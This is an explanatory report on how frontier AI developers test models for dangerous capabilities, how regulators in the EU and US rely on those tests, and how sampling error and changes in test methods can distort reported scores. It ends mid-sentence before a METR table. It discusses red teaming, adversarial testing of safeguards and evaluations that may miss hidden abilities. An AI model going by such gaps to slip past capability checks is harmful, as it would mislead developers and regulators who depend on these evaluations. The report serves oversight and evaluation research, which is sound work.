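# Unreproducible or shifting evaluation methods in frontier AI risk assessments

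## Why regulators rely on AI developers' own risk tests

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few companies, the developers, can afford to train them. Because these models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, developers test them for dangerous abilities before release. They describe the tests, and their reasoning from them, in a risk assessment, which is a documented judgement of how much serious harm the model could cause. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write these assessments into law. But regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them instead of running the tests themselves, so a flaw in a developer's method can lead a regulator to make a bad decision.

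### From a test to a release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a risk assessment usually draws on several kinds. The automated question set requires the fewest resources. Testers give the model several hundred questions, for example about troubleshooting a failed virology experiment, and software marks the answers against a key. A run takes hours, and anyone who has the questions can repeat it. But correct answers don't show that the model can carry out the task in practice, and the score will be inflated if the questions were in the model's training data.

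Agent tasks come closer to testing what a model can do. Testers place the model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, and assign it a job such as taking over a simulated company network. The score is the share of jobs it completes, which depends a good deal on the scaffold, how long the model may run and how many tries it gets.

In expert red teaming, specialists such as microbiologists or professional hackers spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model, then report what they think of it. They notice things that a test scored against an answer key would miss, but another group of experts might reach a different verdict.

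The slowest method is the uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work either with the model or with only ordinary resources such as a search engine, give both groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare the results. This method comes closest to showing whether people do better with the model than without it, which is what a government wants to know. It also costs the most, and a trial with few volunteers gives noisy results. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary Code of Practice for developers, includes all four methods among its examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter in full.

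Suppose a developer worries that its next model could break into corporate networks without human help. It has published a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will add protections or hold the model back. In this case, the threshold is success on half of 40 simulated break-ins. Testers take a helpful-only version of the model, one trained to follow instructions without refusing, and give it five attempts at each network. It gets into 12 of the 40, or 30 per cent. The developer's safety staff then estimate how much better the model might do with tools built after release. They add ten percentage points for that, which brings the total to 40 per cent, still below the 50 per cent threshold. A senior executive approves the release. The result goes into the model report, the public document of test results that many developers call a system card or model card,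 perhaps as a single table row that reads "30 per cent, below threshold".

Everything after the test depends on that 30. If the testers had allowed twenty attempts, or counted a network only when the model got in twice, the figure could have been different, and nobody reading the table would know. The ten-point allowance is also a guess, though a defensible one. Developers who sign the EU chapter commit to a safety margin like this to cover later gains in the model's ability and any ability the tests failed to reveal.

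### Showing that an ability is absent, or that safeguards contain it

Developers define thresholds by ability because they can measure ability before release. Harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet, which is much harder to know in advance. The chapter calls thresholds "systemic risk tiers" and requires them to be measurable, with at least one beyond what the model has reached. Signatories commit to releasing a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable.

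A developer can argue that a model's risk is acceptable because the model lacks the dangerous ability, or because safeguards will contain an ability it has or might have. These safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, and limits on who gets access. Evidence for one argument is of little use for the other. If the released model refuses to attack a network, for example, its refusal training may be working, but the model might still be able to carry out the attack. Testers of ability therefore want a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse. A low score from that version, however, is not evidence that the filters work.

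Testers can't easily show that a model lacks a capability. A model that breaks into a network during a test clearly can do so, but one that fails may still succeed with other prompts, other tools or more computing time. A claim that a model lacks a capability is therefore only as good as the testers' elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Signatories of the Code commit to doing that work to a state-of-the-art standard.

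The argument from safeguards can fail if an attacker later finds a method that testers missed when they simulated attacks. Theft also matters more, because someone who copies the model's files can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers. Signatories of the chapter commit to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and to test them more deeply the more a release depends on them. They must also give the regulator a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model at full ability. As models improve, fewer developers will be able to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities, and that comparison will matter more.

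### Why regulators leave the testing to developers

A regulator relies on a developer's assessment when it uses that assessment in place of its own test or decision. This reliance can range from accepting a score outright, to accepting it after some questions, to using it only to decide what to investigate.

The most obvious reason regulators rely on developers' own tests is that developers control access to the model. Before release, the model sits on the developer's machines, along with the helpful-only version, the training records and the raw outputs that a thorough tester would want. Every extra account created to share them gives a thief another way in, and the EU chapter acknowledges that deep access for testers can put a model's security at risk.

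Expertise is scarcer in government than in the companies, at least in Brussels. The independent experts who chaired the drafting thought the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had hired well but not nearly enough. In a statement published with the chapter in July 2025, they called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the law. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the chapter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

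Money can partly fix this shortage. The same chairs cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example. It has no regulation to enforce, but it recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying far above normal government rates and hiring fast. Governments also know more than any developer about some subjects, most obviously nuclear weapons design, where developers who cannot see the classified material have to rely on proxy tests.

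Proper evaluation is also expensive. It requires computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to catch software bugs and unintended refusals that lower scores. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. A regulator that wanted to repeat the evaluations would need the computing power, staff and time for every serious risk and every major model.

The reporting timetable is another reason regulators rely on developers' tests. Signatories must give the AI Office their full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version without delay. A regulator that waits for the full report before testing will therefore be testing a model that the public may already be using.

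The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for developers who adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence, and that these developers benefit from "increased trust". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors a "trust but verify" approach.

Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. A company that has spent heavily on training a model wants it to score below the threshold, and it also chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the margin. Even honest testers with a launch date may stop looking for problems once the result seems fine. Signatories of the chapter therefore commit to using qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. This helps, but the evaluators still depend on the developer for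 access and time.

### What the law now requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, though the article does not name a protocol. They must also test the models adversarially, document that testing, and assess and reduce the risks.

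The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code of Practice as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Developers that have not signed must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

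Under Article 55, a developer earns a "presumption of conformity" only by meeting a European harmonised standard, and only for the duties the standard covers. The presumption means that a regulator must start from the assumption that the developer complies. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the Code to make their case, but signing it does not earn them the presumption. This leaves the AI Office freer to stop relying on a signatory whose tests turn out to be poor.

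On method, signatories of the chapter commit to "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as possible for the test setting, with large enough samples, for example, and no test questions in the training data.
- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them.

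A developer can show that a test is reproducible by having outsiders repeat it, by securely sending the AI Office the test's data, code and documentation, or by offering some other proof.

Signatories also send the AI Office what the Code calls a Model Report, which is fuller than the public model report. It may be redacted only where national security law requires it. In the report, the developer must explain how it ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions of the model and across test settings. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. The public is entitled only to a summary with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Even for the full report, the chapter does not expressly require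 a developer that changes its method between models to run the old test alongside the new one.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the postponement of other parts of the AI Act did not affect them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer just for giving inaccurate information in reply to a formal request. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission spent the year before the powers took effect in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers to start with dialogue. But Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first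 requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

American lawmakers have focused on publication and honesty. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by including this information in its system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They may not make materially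 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their published safety framework.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements is the part of the act most relevant to test methods. A developer might violate the act by describing a weak test as a strong one, though running a weak test is not clearly a violation. Publishing an accurate score without its method could also mislead readers, but it is unclear whether a court would consider the omission material. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation.

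New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act now defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California does, and the amendments reduce penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk lawyers. The act's main novelty is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If those rules cover test methods, New York could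 become stricter than California. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Federal law could still override all three. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not cancel any state law. Congress could, and its members have circulated several proposals. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July both were among the sponsors of the US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was still in committee in September. Also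 in September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. All of these were still proposals in autumn 2026. The Senate draft would change the most, because officials who could block a model would have to decide whose evidence to rely on.

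The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices without relying on an AI statute. A company that sells a model as safe based on a test it knows to be poor could therefore face action under consumer law, whatever happens to the state acts.

Under any of these laws, a regulator who relies on the invented developer's 30 per cent score could go wrong in three ways. The developer may have changed the test since its last model without telling anyone, so comparing the two models' scores means little. It may have left out how hard its testers tried, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a lack of effort in testing. Or it may have withheld the tasks, the records or the tested version of the model, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

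## What it means for a risk test to be reproducible

Suppose an outside team repeats the invented developer's network test, and the model breaks into 9 of the 40 networks instead of 12. Either team may have made a mistake, or the difference may be due to chance. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator needs a definition of "the same result" and an estimate of how much two results can differ by chance when both teams run the test correctly.

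### Reproducible, replicable and comparable

A test result is reproducible if the same model, materials and procedure give the same result again, within expected random variation. It is replicable if an independent team that builds its own test of the same ability reaches a consistent conclusion. Two scores are comparable if the test methods were similar enough that any difference between the scores reflects a difference between the models.

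A regulator would check the network result's reproducibility by rerunning the test with the developer's 40 networks, scaffold and helpful-only version. An outside laboratory would check its replicability by running the test on 40 networks of its own. Comparability matters once the developer compares its 30 per cent with a previous model's 15 per cent and concludes that the ability has doubled. If the old model had one attempt at each network and the new one had five, the two scores are not comparable, even if both are reproducible. A bridge test, which runs the old and new methods on the same models, can show how much of the rise came from the extra attempts.

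The distinction between reproducing and replicating follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which adopted its own definitions because different fields were using the two words differently. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. The EU Code's reproducibility requirement is close to the first definition, so a developer could meet it with a test whose result no independent test supports.

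The National Academies expect more of a reproduction than of a replication. A second researcher who follows the same steps with the original data and code should often get exactly the same numbers, whereas a replication can fail even when both teams did good work, because the thing they are studying varies. Yet more than half of the attempts in systematic efforts to reproduce computational results across several fields failed, mainly because the original researchers had not supplied enough detail about their data, code and workflow. A regulator who can't reproduce a developer's score should therefore suspect missing records before a false result.

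A reproducible test can still be wrong, because everyone who runs a program with an unnoticed error gets the same wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a mild case. While preparing its virology tests, the company found errors in the way an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had called its tools, and it published revised scores that differed very little from the originals. But an outsider who had repeated the original test with the original software would probably have confirmed the faulty scores.

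A test can also be invalid, meaning that it runs without errors but measures the wrong thing. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic did not believe that the model had become less able. It attributed the drop to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. If that is right, a rerun would give about 0.77 again and be just as misleading. A regulator would need to read the answers to tell whether the score was misleading.

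### Why a rerun rarely gives the identical number

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Agent tasks amplify this variation, because one different command early on can change the rest of the attempt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, in which the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail, so an outside team that paraphrases a developer's prompt is no longer running the same test.

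Testers can remove most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the likeliest token every time. But that can also change the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this with a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one-third on the hardest question to certainty on the easiest. Its average accuracy is two-thirds. At zero temperature, it correctly answers every question on which its chance was better than even, and its score rises to three-quarters. That score also describes a setting that users of the model may never choose. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends running each question several times instead.

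Grading adds more variation. Software can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but someone has to judge long answers, and testers often give that job to another language model. That model's marks can vary from run to run, and they may also change if its maker updates or withdraws it. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, therefore recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample, and using the same grader and marking criteria for every model compared. Its advice on prompts is looser. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may have to prompt each model differently, which makes the results somewhat less comparable.

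The tools used in a test also change. A model that searches the web will find different pages next month, and a new version of a software library can break a task that used to work. The National Academies recommend that researchers record the operating system, hardware and library versions behind a computed result, and keep the outputs of any random step. For an AI test, keeping the outputs means saving the transcripts, so that an outsider can regrade what the model did even if it never repeats it.

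Because of this randomness, nobody can expect two runs to match exactly. The National Academies allow for results that are reproducible only within "an accepted range of variation", and named artificial intelligence as an area where researchers were still working out that range. Statistics can help determine it.

### How far apart chance can put two honest scores

The standard error of a score is roughly the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy. For *n* independent questions marked right or wrong, and a true accuracy of *p*, it is

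$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 per cent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For the difference between two independent scores, A and B, the standard error is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Suppose a developer and a regulator test the same model, each with 100 questions drawn separately from the same large pool, and the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.9. The two scores will therefore fall within 14 points of each other about 95 per cent of the time, so the developer could report 56 per cent and the regulator 44 without either having made a mistake.

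Larger tests narrow the range, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many questions. At a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the ranges are:

| Questions in each test | 95% range for one score | 95% range for the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

Many agent tests have few tasks, because each takes so long to build and run. The invented developer's 12 break-ins out of 40 have a standard error of about 7 points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 16 to 44 per cent. Adding the ten-point allowance for later tools raises the upper end to 54 per cent, above the threshold of 50. The table row "30 per cent, below threshold" shows none of this uncertainty. Miller recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score,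 which would add only two numbers to the developer's row.

### Shared questions, related questions and repeated runs

The range is smaller when both parties use the same questions, because neither can draw an easier set. If a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right, every rerun on those questions will give 50 per cent, although two fresh draws from the pool could differ by 14 points.

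Real models are less consistent than that. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from zero to one across the questions. Two-thirds of the variance in the score then comes from the model's inconsistency, and one-third from the choice of questions. On that assumption, the 95 per cent range for one rerun on the same 100 questions is about 11 points instead of 14. If both parties run every question ten times and average the results, the range falls below 4 points. With separately drawn questions, ten runs each would reduce it only to about 9 points, because rerunning questions does not reduce the variance that comes from choosing them.

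Sharing questions also helps a developer compare two models. If both models tend to do poorly on the same questions, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation caused by question difficulty. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, sharing questions halves the variance of the difference.

Related questions widen the range. The formula for the standard error assumes that each answer is independent of the others, and risk tests can easily break that assumption. Ten questions may concern one laboratory protocol, and a model that misunderstands the protocol may miss all ten. If 100 questions came in ten groups of ten, and the model always got a whole group right or wrong, the test would contain only ten independent observations. The 95 per cent range for the difference between two such tests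 would be about 44 points. Real tests are rarely that bad, but the effect can be large. Miller recalculated the standard error for two tests using results from Anthropic's models. For DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, it was about three times as large as the simple formula gives. For MGSM, which asks the same school maths problems in many languages, it was nearly twice as large. A regulator who used the simple formula on tests like these could accuse a developer over a difference in scores that was due to chance.

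A single run also conceals how consistent the model is. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times and point out that two agents can have the same average while behaving quite differently. One fails the same tasks every time, and the other fails unpredictably. In the network example, a model that always breaks into the same 12 networks has a clear limit. A model that has a 30 per cent chance against each network would get into most of them if an attacker kept trying. (Averaging several runs is different from giving a model several attempts and counting the best, which raises the score itself.)

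To interpret the outside team's result of 9 networks, the regulator needs to know how much the developer's own results vary between runs. The 9 would need an explanation if the developer had run the whole test ten times and got 12 each time, but not if its runs had ranged from 8 to 15.

### What NIST advises

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, separates two quantities that developers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Someone who reruns a developer's test is checking benchmark accuracy, while someone who builds a new test learns more about generalized accuracy.

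Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error margins. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the simple formula gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a test's own questions while the evidence remains too weak to say that one is better at that kind of question. How to read the 30 per cent result likewise depends on what the threshold covers. If it concerns only the 40 networks tested, and the model is consistent, the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 50 per cent. If it is meant to represent corporate networks in general, the range of 16 to 44 per cent is the better guide, provided that the 40 are a fair sample.

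Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and favour a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. It usually gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates a model's inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles, but NIST reports that they answered individual logic puzzles less consistently. Scores on the logic puzzles should therefore vary more between reruns, even though the two averages are about the same. A regulator that applied the same tolerance to every test would be too strict with some and too lenient with others.

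The companion document, AI 800-2, covers how to run automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a voluntary draft, released in January 2026, with practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. According to the Princeton University comment, the draft advises evaluators to document the test's settings, including the number of trials per question, and to analyse the uncertainty in the results. They should also consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that the prompt's format or the task environment may shift scores in ways the statistical analysis does not capture. A published error margin is therefore usually a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

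The Princeton researchers would go further than NIST's January draft and make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by the summer. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the International Network's guidance was complete, but that guidance still links to the January draft.

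### Repeating a study on people

Uplift trials are harder to repeat than automated tests, because people learn from a task and differ from one another. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a trial on novel chemical agents with ten PhD chemists working independently. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded their work against a standard marking scheme. Anthropic reported that the model gave "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, but its discussion of the results gives no scores for either group and no margin of error. A reader cannot tell whether "significant" was meant in the statistical sense. Safety concerns may be a good reason for the omission. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that published uplift studies often leave out important methodological details because of such concerns, and cites an earlier Anthropic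 study as an example.

An outsider could repeat this trial in at least two ways. New graders could mark the same ten pieces of work, which would show whether the scores depend on who does the marking. This is close to what the National Academies mean by reproducing a result. The outsider could also recruit ten new chemists and follow the same procedure. The National Academies would call that a replication because it collects new data, but under the definitions used for automated tests, it looks more like a reproduction with a very wide range of expected variation. The original ten chemists could not simply repeat the trial, because they have already worked on the problem.

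Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of the model for the trial and did not directly compare it with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. A faithful repeat would need that same checkpoint and would have to deal with the model's inconsistency, since participants in the chemical tests complained that its estimates changed when they asked again.

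Even with the right checkpoint, the groups are too small to expect a close match. Suppose chemists' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of the average. With seven people in one group and three in the other, the estimated benefit of the model has a standard error of about 7 points. Two faithful repeats of the trial could then differ by as much as 19 points by chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only three internet-only chemists, so adding hundreds more people to the group with the model would reduce the standard error only to about 6 points.

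Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a trial split 110 people evenly, the difference between two repeats would usually stay within about 5 points on the same scale. But larger trials don't solve every problem. The experts also described models that changed during a study, participants whose skill with AI varied and improved, and a shifting baseline, since people in an "internet only" group may now find AI tools built into the software they normally use. A trial repeated a year later could therefore give a different answer.

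So if a second team ran the chemist trial and found half the benefit, that would show very little. The National Academies warn that a single replication cannot conclusively refute a finding or prove it correct. They also advise against counting a replication as successful only if both studies reach statistical significance, since when two small trials measure the same real effect, one can easily reach significance while the other does not. It would be more useful to combine the two teams' results and see what range of effects remains plausible.

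A very small trial can still detect a very large effect. If all seven chemists with the model had outscored all three without it, luck would be an unlikely explanation. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, so if the model made no difference, that result would have only a 1 in 120 chance of happening.

The more serious worry is how much a developer's decision depends on such small numbers. Anthropic did not list the chemist trial among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it did cite uplift trials as evidence that the model was weak at producing new ideas. It said the strongest single sign came from a plant biology exercise in which all six teams had the model. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three included general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat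 every specialist team, and Anthropic took this as suggesting that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result therefore fits Anthropic's reading, but it could also come from a modest specialist advantage and some luck. Because no team worked without the model, the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

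## Changes in test methods from one model to the next

Developers rarely give two successive models the same test. They fix bugs, replace questions that have become too easy and move to better software, and most of these changes improve the test. But a regulator usually wants to know how much more dangerous a new model is than the last one, and changing the method can create or hide a difference between the two models' scores.

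### What developers change, and what they disclose

A developer may change the questions, the answer format, or the grader. It may also drop a test, redefine the capability threshold, or rely on staff opinions of the model instead of scores.

Changing only the marking rule can greatly change a model's score. On a benchmark of legal tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers met 92 per cent of the marking criteria on average, but the same answers met every criterion on only 17 per cent of the tasks. A developer that switched from the first measure to the second between models could make a better model look far worse.

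How badly a change in test method misleads readers depends on what the developer discloses. If it doesn't mention the change, readers will compare the two scores as if the method were the same. If it announces the change but not the effect on scores, they know that the comparison is unreliable but have no alternative. If it also publishes a bridge test, they can compare the models on the same method.

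OpenAI has often announced a change without reporting how it affected the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. The *GPT-5.6* card repeats the warning. A reader could look up the old figures, but couldn't tell whether a difference came from the updated model or from chance.

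OpenAI gave readers more information when it changed the scoring of HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Longer answers tended to earn more marks, so it began adjusting scores for length. It recomputed earlier models' scores and published the adjusted and unadjusted figures together. The adjustment widened GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.1 Instant from 0.1 points (50.9 to 50.8) to 1.8 points.

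A developer can also announce a change that it has not made. When Anthropic published the Mythos 5 system card in June 2026, it said it had updated the grading of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. The original grader rejected some correct shapes because of how a model had written them. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the published scores did not use the new grading. It expects the effect to be negligible and plans to include the change in future cards. BenchCAD is not a test of dangerous abilities, and this looks like an ordinary slip. Still, for about two weeks, anyone who followed the published method would have run a different test from Anthropic's.

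### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported results on 350 of SecureBio's questions, in multiple-choice form with a single correct answer each. o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1.

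SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires a model to find all the correct answers to a question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, noticed the contrast while checking developers' reports against a reporting standard:

| Model | One correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
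| o3 | 59% | 44% |

Suppose OpenAI had used the easier format for o1 and the harder one for o3. A reader would have seen a fall of 15 points, from 59 to 44, and might have concluded that the new model was less dangerous. On the harder format alone, o3 gained 9 points. The apparent fall combines that gain with the 24 points that o1 lost when the format changed:

$$44-59 \;=\; \underbrace{(44-35)}_{\text{models: }+9} \;+\; \underbrace{(35-59)}_{\text{format: }-24} \;=\; -15$$

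The harder format lowered o1's score by 24 points but o3's by only 15, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one format to the other. A regulator who subtracted o1's 24-point drop from o3's 59 per cent would have predicted 35 per cent and missed the improvement altogether. The safe course is to run both models on the new test.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may no longer distinguish between the models. The harder format also magnifies small gains. If a model judges each of a question's five statements correctly 81 per cent of the time, independently, it will get all five right about 35 per cent of the time. If its accuracy on each statement rises to 85 per cent, that figure rises to about 44 per cent.

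The table is an imperfect bridge test. OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself, so the format may not explain all of the drop. The 9-point gain is more reliable because SecureBio tested both models in the same format. With about 350 questions, two equally able models would usually score within 7 points of each other, even if they answered different questions.

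OpenAI named the format in its card, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so none of this shows that OpenAI hid anything. Reed and colleagues object that OpenAI did not explain how the choice of format might affect the result. In the same card, OpenAI gave a better account of a format change to ProtocolQA, another laboratory test. It turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, explained that this made them harder, and had 19 PhD scientists answer them to set a new human baseline.

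A harder test format needs a new human baseline, because people find it harder too. In the o3 card, OpenAI gave the average human score on the virology test as 40 per cent. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, a test with the same name and number of questions has a median expert score of 22.1 per cent. This matches the expert score Anthropic uses for the harder format, so OpenAI seems to have switched formats. A model that scored 30 per cent would be well below the earlier baseline but above the later one. OpenAI does not explain the new baseline in the later card, though it may have done so in a card between the two.

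Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same early, single-answer version of the test and gave no human score. Reed and colleagues instead used the experts' score from the harder format, and noted the mismatch. This makes the model look better relative to the experts than it would if both had taken the same test.

Comparisons between developers can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported 56 per cent for Mythos 5 in June 2026. o3 had scored 59 per cent the year before, but only 44 per cent when it had to find every correct answer. Comparing Mythos 5 with o3's higher score suggests no progress.

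### A bridge test that changed the picture

One of Anthropic's tests of automated AI research measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had been unknowingly changing the method, because its virtual machines could run on several kinds of processor and the measured speed depended on which kind a run got. It then kept the processor the same for every run and repeated the test on eight earlier models, with roughly 30 trials for each.

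Mythos 5 achieved a 69.6-fold speedup on the corrected test. The published figure for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, was 42.4, so the new model appeared to be 64 per cent better. When Anthropic reran Mythos Preview on the corrected test, it scored 60.8, which reduced the lead to 14 per cent. The apparent 1.64-fold improvement is the product of a 1.43-fold increase from correcting the test and a 1.14-fold improvement from the new model.

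The rerun also made an earlier jump look larger. Mythos Preview was about 1.4 times as good as Claude Opus 4.6 in the published figures and almost twice as good on the corrected test. A regulator using the published figures to find a sudden acceleration would have placed it at the wrong model.

The correction hardly changed some scores but raised one by 59 per cent, so rerunning one or two old models would not have been enough to correct the rest. While checking the old figures, Anthropic also found that it had mistakenly printed 16.5 instead of 22.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

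The bridge test is thorough, but it came too late to affect a decision, because every recent model had already passed the level at which the test could rule out dangerous ability, and Anthropic had stopped relying on it.

### METR's revised time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes two changes to the measure. METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tasks.

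METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already rated and published the old and new figures together. These are four of them, in minutes, with their confidence intervals:

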